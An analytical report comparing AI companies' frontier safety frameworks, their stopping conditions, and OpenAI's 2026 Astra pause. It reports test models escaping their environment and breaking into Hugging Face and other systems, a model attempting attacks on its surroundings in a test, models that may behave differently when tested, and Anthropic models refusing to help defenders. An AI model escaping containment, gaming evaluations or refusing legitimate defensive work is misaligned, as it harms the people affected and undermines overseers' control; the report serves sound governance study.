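Google is more open about why it chose each security level. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it recommends Level 2+, a baseline standard with additional protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. It reasons that a leak could be highly damaging because some of these weapons are hard to defend against, but it also expects that the people who would gain most from the model's help are unlikely to be able to steal it. A weakness of this argument is that a skilled group could steal the weights and publish them, and unskilled people could then use them.

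Google recommends Level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI development, since someone who stole it could use it to build more powerful models. It recommends Level 4 for a model that can fully automate the work of any Google AI research team, and accepts that this may slow innovation considerably. It recommends only Level 2+ for manipulation, because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself.

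When Google justifies its precautions, it weighs their drawbacks as well as the risks they address. It says safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation", and it may accept weaker security if it judges that the benefits of openly releasing a model's weights outweigh the risks. Other companies mention drawbacks more briefly. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group tries to recommend measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Meta promises to prevent theft or tampering at its critical risk level only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Oddly, Meta omits this qualification at the high level, which is less dangerous.

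None of these companies publishes figures for the benefits or the costs. It would help if they at least kept both separate from the risk. A company could reasonably tolerate more risk from a model that speeds up vaccine research than from one that writes advertisements, and it could say so when setting its tolerance. Google considers costs when it chooses the safeguard, but its case for moderate security against hacking mixes costs with risk, so a reader can't tell whether Google would choose stricter security if it were cheaper.

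### Safety cases

A company can also argue for a release without calculating a probability. Google requires a safety case before it releases a model that has reached a critical capability level. If the level concerns AI research, Google also requires one before high-risk internal use.

According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can make a safety case by arguing that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that controls would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. OpenAI lists similar claims for a model that might act against its developers' intentions. For example, it could claim that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously, that human and AI overseers would detect and stop harmful actions, or that the model applies human values consistently in new situations. For misuse, its claims concern refusals, monitoring and trusted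 access.

These claims can fail in different ways. A claim that a model lacks an ability no longer holds when the model improves or users find better ways to elicit that ability. A claim about a model's values is difficult to test, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. A claim about monitoring can hold even for a very capable model, but only if the monitors act faster than the attacker. A good safety case would therefore include the conditions that would invalidate it. Under OpenAI's governance framework, staff must document why the remaining risk is acceptable and when that justification might no longer hold.

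A safety case still has to end with a finding that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google's reviewers may consider how well the safeguards work, how widely Google will release the model, what other public models can do and how often people have attempted this kind of misuse. Google doesn't specify how to combine these factors or what level of risk is unacceptable, so two reviewers could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether to release the model.

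### Risks that a framework leaves out

If a framework excludes a risk, the company doesn't have to justify any level of safeguard against it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore depends heavily on its list of "tracked" capabilities, those that it tests before covered releases and for which it prepares safeguards. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
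- **Measurable:** it can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach OpenAI's bar for severe harm.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with existing tools such as those of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could remedy it.

Meta's current framework has four similar criteria. It has no separate test for measurability, but a risk counts as plausible only if Meta can define a threat scenario to simulate.

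Measurability differs from the other criteria because it depends on the state of testing as well as on the danger. In 2025, for example, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks from its tracked list to a list of research topics. Some of its reasons concerned likelihood, since a bomb-maker needs fissile material and specialised equipment that a chatbot can't supply. But OpenAI also said that it couldn't fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. That is a good reason to work with governments, as OpenAI says it will, but it doesn't reduce the risk.

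#### OpenAI and persuasion

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI used to assess whether its models could persuade or manipulate people, for example to swing an election. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework. It now handles persuasion through rules on how its models should behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and investigations of misuse. A model's persuasive ability can therefore no longer delay its release under the framework.

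OpenAI argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that persuasion didn't fit its criteria for severe harm, but it didn't say which criterion persuasion failed. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to limiting the framework to specific, measurable threats that pass every test on the list. The only technical ground he could find for leaving out persuasion was the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He also argued that a preparedness framework should track risks long before they become problems.

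Other experts disagreed about the decision. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that the decision was a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. An AI safety researcher who asked not to be named thought it reasonable to handle persuasion through the terms of service, because it is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than help with a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum defends narrow frameworks more generally, arguing that special rules suit risks whose effects could be instantaneous or irreversible. A released pathogen fits that description because nobody can recall it, whereas a company that discovers a propaganda campaign can close the accounts behind it.

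This defence works for some kinds of persuasion. It is weaker for elections, because a country may have to live with a manipulated result for years even if investigators later uncover the campaign. OpenAI's criterion covers harm that is slow but irremediable, so OpenAI needed to explain why this harm would not qualify. Google also thinks that manipulation would do its damage slowly and that society could resist it, but it kept the category and uses these points to argue for moderate security. A Google model that reached the manipulation level would still need a safety case before release.

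Harmful manipulation is back as a risk category in OpenAI's legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, alongside hacking, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and still expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand. The framework sets out levels of ability for the other three categories but not for manipulation, so there is no threshold that would trigger a precaution against it.

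#### Cohere and autonomy

Cohere excludes autonomy, self-replication, radiological and nuclear risks. The company says, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues, that studies of these risks are limited in "their methodological maturity and transparency" and often lack clear theoretical threat models. Cohere was unusually explicit about its reasons, but Stelling and colleagues scored it at 10% or less for justifying its exclusions, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored higher.

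Cohere is right that the evidence is immature, but that doesn't show the danger is small. Other companies responded to the same uncertainty without excluding the risk. OpenAI made autonomous replication a research topic, and Meta includes loss of control even though it calls its own threat modelling for that risk nascent. Google's stealth level takes effect when the company can't rule out a loss of human control. Cohere could have adopted a similar trigger with little added burden, because if its models are nowhere near autonomous, the trigger would never apply.

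Nine of the twelve frameworks cover two to four areas of risk, and most don't explain why they leave out others. Stelling and colleagues also found almost no commitment to look for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet. Google says in its 2026 text that it continues to look for new risk areas, but it doesn't describe a specific procedure for finding them.

### The missing links

The next table compares what four companies publish for each link in the chain. It uses the versions in force in early December 2026, including both of OpenAI's frameworks.

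| Link | OpenAI | Meta | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat scenarios | Short descriptions | Yes, without the detailed steps | Outlined only | Outlined only |
| Severity | Two numerical definitions | In words | In words, undefined | In words |
| Probability | Estimated, no figures | No figures | No figures | Estimated, no figures |
| Tolerance | "Sufficiently minimize" the risk | Risk of a "moderate or lower" model | "Acceptable level" | "Acceptable" |
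| Capability thresholds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mentions tiers without defining them |

xAI's wording on residual risk needs a comment. The company writes that it considers "the scale and probability of harm" and reviews "the risk tiers" for each category. The two sentences containing these phrases appear word for word in the governance framework that OpenAI published a month earlier. OpenAI's document defines tiers for most categories, whereas xAI's chapter on risk management defines none, so its reference to them tells the reader very little.

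The table is consistent with Stelling and colleagues' main finding on risk tolerance, which was that no company expressed its tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. Several companies have since replaced the texts the researchers scored. The highest score on this criterion was 10%, which OpenAI received for putting numbers on severity alone. The companies also disclosed almost nothing about how they had decided what risk to accept or whom they had consulted.

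Stelling and colleagues found that no company set a measurable target for misuse safeguards, but the August 2025 version of xAI's framework that they scored required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test before deployment. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) counted this as a quantitative threshold. xAI kept the requirement in its December version but left it out of the risk-management chapter of its 2026 framework.

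A 1-in-20 answer rate is not equivalent to the 95% reduction in the worked example, though the figures look similar. An attacker can rephrase a question and try again. If each attempt had an independent 1-in-20 chance of success, the attacker would be more likely than not to get an answer within 14 tries. But making a weapon takes many steps, and a single refusal at a crucial step might stop the project. Without a threat scenario that connects answers to attacks, nobody can say whether 1 in 20 is strict or lax. xAI also required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a test that pressures models to lie. That target was also measurable, but a model could meet it while lying in almost half of the cases.

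Finally, Stelling and colleagues found that no company had shown in advance that its safeguards would keep risk below its tolerance. This was almost inevitable, because a company can't show that a risk is below a tolerance it hasn't stated. Google came closest, scoring 50% because it linked its security levels to particular threats, while OpenAI and Meta scored 25%. Ten of the twelve companies also scored 10% or less for monitoring changes outside the model that affect risk, such as attackers becoming more skilled. Such changes could raise a risk from 1 in 500 to 1 in 50 even if the model stayed the same.

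### Are the probabilities too uncertain to use?

Companies reply that nobody can yet estimate these probabilities well. Google warns that its risk assessments will often be partly subjective. xAI says the likelihood of particular loss-of-control scenarios is difficult to predict, and Meta notes that experts disagree widely about how AI will develop. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) allows for better risk-management techniques as they mature.

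This reply has a lot of merit. Insurers can estimate the risk of house fires because houses burn down every year, but there is no comparable record of AI-assisted pandemics. In the worked example, a tenfold error moved the required safeguards from 95% to either 50% or 99.5%, and real estimates could easily be further off. Stelling and colleagues accept that defining tolerances and measuring risk for frontier AI may require methods that don't exist yet, which could explain why even the combined best practices scored lowest on this part of their study.

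A precise figure could also mislead readers or encourage manipulation. Suppose the company in the example has safeguards that remove only 80% of the risk. It could still appear to meet its tolerance by lowering its estimate of the unprotected risk from 1 in 500 to 1 in 2,000. If it didn't publish the evidence behind the estimate, the calculation would look rigorous without showing that the risk was within tolerance.

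But the reply covers only part of the chain. A company can decide how much risk to tolerate before it knows how large the risk is, just as a city can set a limit for lead in drinking water before it has tested every pipe. Companies can also measure how often their safeguards fail under a specified attack, as xAI crudely did. The uncertainty lies mainly in the step between these two, which is estimating how many people would attempt an attack and how much the model would help them.

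Two of the companies say they already make such estimates. OpenAI says in its governance framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from hacking, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. xAI says it estimates both for the risks it identifies. If these estimates are good enough to inform a release decision, the companies could publish them as ranges, along with the main assumptions. They may have good reasons to withhold some details, since a precise account of how an attack might succeed could help an attacker. But a range such as "between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 50" would reveal very little.

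A range would also show how strict the safeguards might need to be. With those two figures and a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, the safeguards would need to remove between 50% and 99.5% of the risk. A cautious company would build for 99.5%, or limit the release until it had a better estimate. But stricter safeguards also block legitimate researchers, and at the lower end of the range most of that strictness would be unnecessary. The company would then have to explain how much legitimate research it was willing to block for the extra safety. If it used words like "acceptable" and "sufficiently" instead, it could make the same choice without explaining it.

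## What the frameworks say about when to stop

If a company can't reduce a risk to a level it accepts, the only precaution left is to stop. A usable stopping condition has five parts: a trigger, a list of what stops, a person who declares the halt, a duration, and the evidence needed to restart. Staff will have to improvise any part the company leaves out, probably when a finished model is ready for release.

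### The five parts

Anthropic's 2025 policy, which is no longer in force, had the most complete stopping condition among those that METR collected. It applied when a model needed ASL-3 protections that Anthropic couldn't put in place immediately. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, could first approve interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as storing the weights on an isolated network. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic promised to replace a released model with a weaker one, and to delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also compare any model in pretraining, the first main stage of training, with the model it couldn't protect, and pause training if the new one was at least as capable.

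The training pause had no fixed end date. It would last until Anthropic had implemented the security standard and "established it is sufficient for the model".

Other companies use different triggers. OpenAI halts development when a model's abilities reach its Critical threshold. Microsoft and G42 stop when their safeguards fall short, so someone at the company must first acknowledge the shortfall. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, has the most unusual trigger. It depends partly on whether tests exist, which is much easier to establish than whether a model is dangerous. If Magic's models pass certain benchmark scores before it has adequate tests for dangerous capabilities, it "will halt further model development" until the tests are ready.

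Companies also need to say what counts as development. Safety work often involves further training, for example to make a model refuse dangerous requests, so a ban on all training would stop the company from fixing the problem. G42 avoids this by pausing only "further capabilities development". OpenAI writes "halt further development" without an exception, though it presumably doesn't mean to ban safety training.

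The wording matters most in the conditions for restarting development. OpenAI's halt ends once it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. On its own, this would let development resume once the measures were planned, even if they had not been implemented. Another passage largely prevents this by requiring safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, and it covers both models that have reached the Critical level and those that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. Microsoft would stay paused "until the point at which mitigation practices evolve to meet the risk", but it doesn't specify what evidence would show this or who would judge it.

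### The texts compared

The table uses the current frameworks of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. It uses the clauses METR quoted in December 2025 for Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA and G42, and the August 2025 framework for xAI. No company sets a time limit on a halt, so one column covers both how long the halt lasts and what evidence ends it.

| Company | Trigger | What halts | Who decides | What ends the halt |
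|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (High) | A model reaches the High level | Release | The CEO or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| OpenAI (Critical) | A model reaches the Critical level | Further development | The same | Specified safeguards, which must then work during development |
| Google | A model reaches a tracked or critical level | External release; also high-risk internal use at the AI research and stealth levels | The "appropriate governance function" | A finding that residual risk is acceptable |
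| Meta | A model would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario | Release and development, by implication | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | Safeguards "defined, implemented, and validated" |
| Amazon | Safeguards can't control a critical capability | Release only | Not named in the clause | Further safeguards, identified and in place |
| Microsoft | A risk it "cannot sufficiently mitigate" | Development and deployment | Not named in the clause | Better mitigation practices |
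| NVIDIA | "When necessary" | Development | Not named in the clause | Not stated |
| G42 | It can't achieve a required level of protection | Capabilities development if security falls short; deployment is "restricted" if other safeguards do | Not named in the clause | Not stated |
| xAI | Failing scores on two tests; for a shutdown, xAI's own judgement | Release; it "may" shut down a running system | Not named in the clause | For release, passing scores |
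| Anthropic | A "highly capable" model, plus conditions about competitors | Development and deployment, "as needed" | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A strong argument that the risk is contained, or the loss of Anthropic's lead |

Amazon has the clearest example of a partial stopping rule. It promises not to deploy a model whose dangerous capability it can't control, but it doesn't promise to stop developing that model or a more capable successor.

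Google writes its rules as conditions for going ahead, and some are stricter than others. External releases "take place only after" the governance function finds the residual risk acceptable, which rules out a release without that finding. For development, Google writes that it will deem the risk acceptable *if* certain conditions hold, which strictly leaves open what happens when they don't. The condition about deployment safeguards doesn't apply to further development, so inadequate security is the only listed problem that could stop a training run, and Google can accept less security than it recommends. The April 2026 version is firmer in one respect. The previous version, as METR quotes it, introduced the conditions with "if, for example", and the new one drops "for example".

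In its 2025 framework, Meta said "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta couldn't mitigate the risk. In the introduction to the 2026 replacement, Meta instead promises to implement the measures listed in a table, and writes that it "would deploy or develop the model when safeguards are defined, implemented, and validated". This implies that Meta won't continue development until the safeguards are in place, but Meta no longer says outright that it will stop. The new trigger does, however, apply to more models than the old one.

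The commitments in Anthropic's current text are firmly worded but apply in few cases. Anthropic promises to delay only "highly capable" models, which it defines by their effect on AI research. A model meets the definition if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in pace, plausibly because AI is automating the research. A model would not meet it just by being able to help a well-resourced team build a weapon as destructive as COVID-19. For that danger, Anthropic promises protections and advice to policymakers, but it does not promise to halt.

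Even for a highly capable model, Anthropic's framework requires a delay only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained. In other cases Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing", which does not oblige it to pause. Anthropic chose this approach because it feared that pausing alone would put the least careful developers in the lead.

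### Why METR and SaferAI reach different results

METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had both. Naver, Amazon and xAI had conditions only for deployment, Magic and NVIDIA had them only for development, and Cohere had neither.

Stelling and colleagues scored the companies on the same matter and were much less impressed. Four companies scored 50% and the other eight scored 25% or less, so at least four of the eight companies that METR credited with a condition for halting development must be in the lower group.

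METR recorded whether a framework contained the element, while SaferAI scored how well the company had worked it out. NVIDIA's only relevant words in METR's collection are "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". METR counts them the same as Microsoft's promise to pause, although NVIDIA doesn't say what would make a pause necessary. METR also counts Google DeepMind, because of the conditions for acceptable risk described above. SaferAI gives only 25% for limited information, so a company can easily appear in METR's count and still score near the bottom in SaferAI's ratings.

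The count shows that most companies accept in principle that they might have to stop, but the scores are better for predicting whether they would. The missing details matter more for that prediction than whether the word "pause" appears.

Several entries in both studies describe frameworks that companies have since replaced. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, four of the eight companies that METR listed as having conditions for halting development, have published new versions. Anthropic's conditions have changed the most, because its duty to pause used to depend on its own safeguards and now depends partly on its competitors. Microsoft's February 2026 version also covers loss of control and harmful manipulation, which METR did not list among the threats in the earlier version. xAI has also replaced the text that its deployment entry describes. OpenAI's entry still describes its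 current framework, which OpenAI is revising.

### Why release is easier to stop than training

A release is a single event that someone has to approve. If the company withholds approval, it loses revenue for a while but keeps the model and can release it later. Training takes a long time, and dangerous abilities may emerge partway through, so the company has to test during the run to stop in time.

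The frameworks don't guarantee tests early in training. OpenAI tests every covered model before deployment, but it commits to testing a checkpoint (a saved version from partway through development) only if its forecasts and threat models justify it. Google checks for a material change in ability when it completes a round of post-training, the later stage that refines a model's skills and behaviour. Either company could therefore finish most of a model's training before discovering that the model is dangerous.

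Stopping development also disrupts more people's work. Researchers lose access to the model, expensive computers may sit idle, and later models are delayed. OpenAI, which halted some of its own research in the summer of 2026, reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from meeting its new security standards. Outsiders are also less able to enforce this kind of stop, because customers can see whether a company has released a model but not whether it has paused a training run.

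Stopping training is difficult but still important, because waiting until release can be too late. METR gives two reasons for halting development. First, a thief can steal the weights of an unreleased model. Second, developers may be able to detect and correct some dangers, such as a model that deceives them about its aims, only during training.

G42 pauses capabilities development if its security is too weak, because thieves can steal a model's weights as soon as they exist. It restricts deployment if its safeguards against misuse are too weak, because outside users can misuse the model only once they have access. These rules are sensible for theft and misuse, but they don't address a model that causes harm by itself while the developer is using it.

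### Use inside the company

Suppose a company finishes training a model in January and plans to release it in June. Until then, its staff use the model to write code and run experiments. A rule that covers only public release would not apply until June, even if the model had access to the company's most sensitive systems and was helping to build its successor.

Anthropic writes that the near-term risk of sabotage is probably greatest from AI systems used heavily inside major AI companies. Such systems might manipulate how the company trains its next models and the evidence it uses to judge their safety. But most of Anthropic's rules for internal use concern disclosure. If it determines that an internal model could pose risks of this kind well beyond those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Its next Risk Report must then discuss how it decided to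 use the model and whether that decision still looks reasonable, but Anthropic could use the model throughout that time.

Google does more to control internal use in advance, at least at its stealth and AI research levels, where high-risk internal deployments must wait until Google has made its finding on residual risk. OpenAI's testing rules cover AI agents that it deploys only internally, if they represent a substantial increase in capability. But testing an agent doesn't stop anyone from using it, and the next step depends on which threshold the agent has crossed.

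The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes, sets a broader rule. Signatories may develop, market or use a model only if they have found its systemic risks acceptable. They must also act before proceeding if they can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable. Signatories still decide what is acceptable, but the rule applies continuously from training through release.

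### Should companies fix the conditions in advance?

Stelling and colleagues argue that a company should commit in advance to pausing development or deployment if it can't achieve the level of control it requires. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and competition gives companies a reason to put speed before safety. A company that has already stated its conditions can't quietly relax them when a launch is near. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) similarly urges Anthropic to "reverse the RSP 3.0 walk-back on pause commitments" and so restore the credibility of its promises.

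The point about credibility is strong. A company that promises only to consider a pause will keep its promise whatever it does, so nobody learns anything from its record. Employees who think it should stop have no text to cite, and governments and other developers can't plan around the promise.

Fixed conditions also help a company prepare, because some security improvements take a long time and the company can learn early which standard it must meet to avoid delaying its next training run. OpenAI says it will start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. This works best if the company already knows which safeguards the threshold requires. OpenAI had not specified them for the Critical level before Astra reached it.

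The main objection is that companies can't yet measure the triggers well. Some of the best evidence is in the change log of Anthropic's policy, which records problems with its earlier rules. Anthropic once treated a certain level of ability to replicate and adapt autonomously as a trigger for stronger protections. In 2024 it concluded that models at that level would not need them and turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further evaluation. If it had kept the rule, it might have delayed a model because of a danger it no longer believed in.

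Anthropic stopped using tests specified in advance. It said these tests might miss emerging risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. A rule requiring thorough testing every three months had led teams to favour frequent tests over better ones, so Anthropic extended the interval to six months.

Numbers alone don't solve the problem. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research already includes a number: a doubling of the rate of progress, meaning two years' progress in one. If larger computers and better algorithms made training nine times more effective in a normal year, a doubled rate would make it 9 × 9 = 81 times more effective. Anthropic still had to revise the threshold in July 2026, because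 it was unclear how to treat a case in which AI greatly accelerated research but other factors slowed it, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic decided that this case would not count, and also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

False alarms could be common even with good tests. Suppose 20 out of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. It will flag 19 dangerous models and 49 safe ones, so about seven in ten alarms will be false. A company that halted development at every alarm would usually be halting work on a safe model, and its managers would soon want to ignore the test.

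But the same example shows why a company shouldn't abandon the trigger. A second test of the same quality, applied only to the 68 flagged models, would still flag about 18 dangerous models but only two or three safe ones. The company could pause briefly after the first alarm and halt for longer only if the second test confirmed it. However, requiring both tests to agree would miss about two dangerous models, compared with one for the first test alone. The result would be worse if both tests had the same weaknesses, which is likely when one team designs them.

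Meta's 2025 framework had such a procedure. If a model appeared to enable a threat scenario, Meta would pause development while it investigated whether other barriers to a catastrophe remained. If they did, Meta would add the new scenarios to its framework and assess the model again. If they didn't, it would not develop the model further until it had found adequate mitigations. The early pause limited the harm from a false alarm, and Meta didn't need to be certain before it acted.

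The measurement problem is therefore a good reason to let companies update their tests, but not to put off the whole decision. A company that distrusts its tests can still settle who may order a halt, which work must stop, and who has to be convinced before it resumes. In the clauses METR quotes, Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA and G42 don't name anyone to make the decision, and improving the tests would not change that.

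## What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026 when stopping was at issue

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted work on unfinished models in 2026, which gives some evidence of how companies stop in practice. OpenAI's case tests a framework more directly, because it was the first time one of the company's models reached the Critical level. In November, Anthropic announced a set of pauses that its framework did not require.

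### The Astra case, July to September

In July 2026, models OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face breach a week after it happened. It first paused its frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Staff then reviewed the affected work piece by piece. Some of it resumed under new controls, and some needed further changes first.

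On 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a model that had played no part in the breach. It announced this the next day. A model meets the Critical threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

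In its 7 August statement, OpenAI said it was pausing internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Other work on the model could continue with more monitoring. OpenAI also said it would ask government agencies and outside safety organisations to test the model.

On 18 August OpenAI gave more detail, saying it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations went ahead to check the models' behaviour and the new safeguards. Many other workloads were waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work. This was a sensible way to fill a gap in the framework's halt rule, which makes no exception for safety work.

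The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI said that it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs and that Astra's safeguards now reduced the risk enough for release.

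OpenAI planned to release the model with its most advanced hacking functions restricted. Forlini reported that a small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, would get them first. More defenders would get access later through the Daybreak Blue programme. A spokesperson told reporters that the pause after the breach and the extra safety work had delayed the release by some weeks. OpenAI has since released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

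### OpenAI's actions beside its framework

The table compares the Preparedness Framework's rules for a Critical model with what OpenAI did. OpenAI applies the rule on safeguards during development "irrespective of deployment plans", so the rule covered Astra before any decision to release the model.

| Framework text | What OpenAI did | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| The halt applies when a model reaches the Critical level | Began pausing Astra work when it could not rule that level out | OpenAI acted earlier than the halt rule required |
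| Halt development until a Critical standard has been specified | Paused Astra work that failed the new controls and continued the rest | Depends on when OpenAI specified the standard |
| Safeguards must sufficiently minimise risk during development | Tightened security and monitoring, with some work still paused on 1 September | Outsiders can't tell |
| Safeguards must sufficiently minimise risk before release | Found that they did, and restricted hacking functions | OpenAI published some test results but no pass mark |

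#### The case that OpenAI complied

Several news reports treated the slowdown as the framework working as intended. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the framework required slower development. Constantin's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (2026) likewise said the steps followed the rules for a model this capable. Security Affairs' *OpenAI Pauses Astra Model Over Critical Cybersecurity Risk Concerns* called slowing a model down, rather than only documenting the risk, a meaningful choice.

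The timing is the best evidence for this reading. OpenAI acted while it was still in doubt, made its conclusion public within a day and accepted a delay to a product it wanted to sell. It could have kept training while it tested until it was certain. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was proud the company was "erring on the side of caution".

#### The case that OpenAI wrote the standard too late

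When Astra's results came in, the framework listed no safeguards for Critical models. OpenAI's posts indicate that it worked out the details that summer. On 18 August it wrote that in the weeks after the breach it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements for frontier research. On 1 September it wrote that it had held back certain larger runs while it "established higher bars" for their training environment.

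OpenAI therefore set the standard after it knew how capable Astra was, roughly what each control would cost and how long it would have to delay the release. It then judged that Astra had met the standard. The standard may still be strict, but OpenAI lost the advantage of setting it before it had a nearly finished model it wanted to release.

#### Which reading fits better

Whether OpenAI broke the halt rule depends on two dates that the framework lets it choose, including the date on which it "specified" a Critical standard. The 7 August statement lists types of controls, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. If that list counts as a standard, the duty to halt ended almost as soon as it could have begun. If the standard did not exist until OpenAI worked out detailed requirements later in August, the Astra training that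 continued in between is harder to reconcile with "halt further development".

The other date in question is when Astra "reached" the threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI said only that it couldn't rule out that Astra had done so. The new requirements already existed by the time it announced a firm finding, so on a strict reading, the duty to halt may never have applied.

So OpenAI probably complied with the wording, but the wording required little. A company that controls both dates can finish writing its standard before it makes the finding that would have required it to stop. OpenAI doesn't appear to have used this freedom to avoid slowing down, since it slowed down before the finding, but another company with the same wording could.

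The restart of the large run is harder to assess than the pause. On 18 August, OpenAI said it wanted more evidence of alignment before proceeding. On 1 September, it said the run had restarted after new safety and security requirements were in place, but it gave no test results for that decision.

### The evidence for releasing Astra

OpenAI published more about why it considered Astra safe to release. In tests designed to trick the models into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the July breach. The test gave models very hard tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests when its production safeguards were off, and Astra never did.

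These are large improvements, but they don't show whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI had not said in advance what refusal rate a Critical model needed, so nobody can say whether 91.5% was enough. The figure also covers only the model's own refusals, and OpenAI's other protections might catch some of the remaining 8.5%.

The result of zero is encouraging but narrow. OpenAI designed the test after it knew how its models had misbehaved, and it had put special effort into training Astra to respect security restrictions. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues more generally in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that outsiders can hardly tell whether a company's training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on alignment benchmarks. She adds that companies don't yet make structured safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or disprove.

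### Critics and OpenAI's replies

John Strand, who owns a security company, told Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*, that AI companies had warned others more than a year earlier about the need for safeguards but had not put them in place themselves. He wanted meaningful outside oversight. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, welcomed the pauses as a first step. But he told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that the field needed predictable and verifiable pacing rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

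Nick Mo, who runs another security company, made nearly the opposite complaint. He told Muncaster that models with downloadable weights already have similar abilities and that criminals use versions with the refusals removed, so limiting legitimate customers' access would mainly hurt defenders. The July breach offers some support for this. According to Forlini, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to fight off the attack, but they refused, so it turned to an open Chinese model. This is a good argument for giving defenders early access, as OpenAI planned to do, but a weaker one against the pause in training, which did not take any existing tool away from them.

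OpenAI told Axios and other reporters that its new measures were part of a broader tightening as models improve, not simply a reaction to the breach. That answers the criticism that it was merely responding to bad publicity, but not the criticism that the standard came late, because a planned tightening could have started before Astra's test results.

OpenAI also said later tests indicated that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the breach. This may reassure customers, but it also means that a model under internal test could do something that a released model could not. OpenAI had not been monitoring the unreleased model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, quoted in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

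### What monitoring costs, and the planned revision

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds overhead of roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, though the figure varies considerably between workloads. Inference is the computing a model does to produce output, as opposed to updating its weights. Constantin called this overhead "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it. If a training run uses 1,000 units of computing, of which 600 are monitored inference, the monitoring would add about 120 units, or 12% of the run.

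Even a 12% overhead is substantial for a company short of computing power. Unlike a two-week pause, a monitoring requirement makes every later model slower or more expensive to train. A rival that doesn't monitor can use that computing power to improve capabilities.

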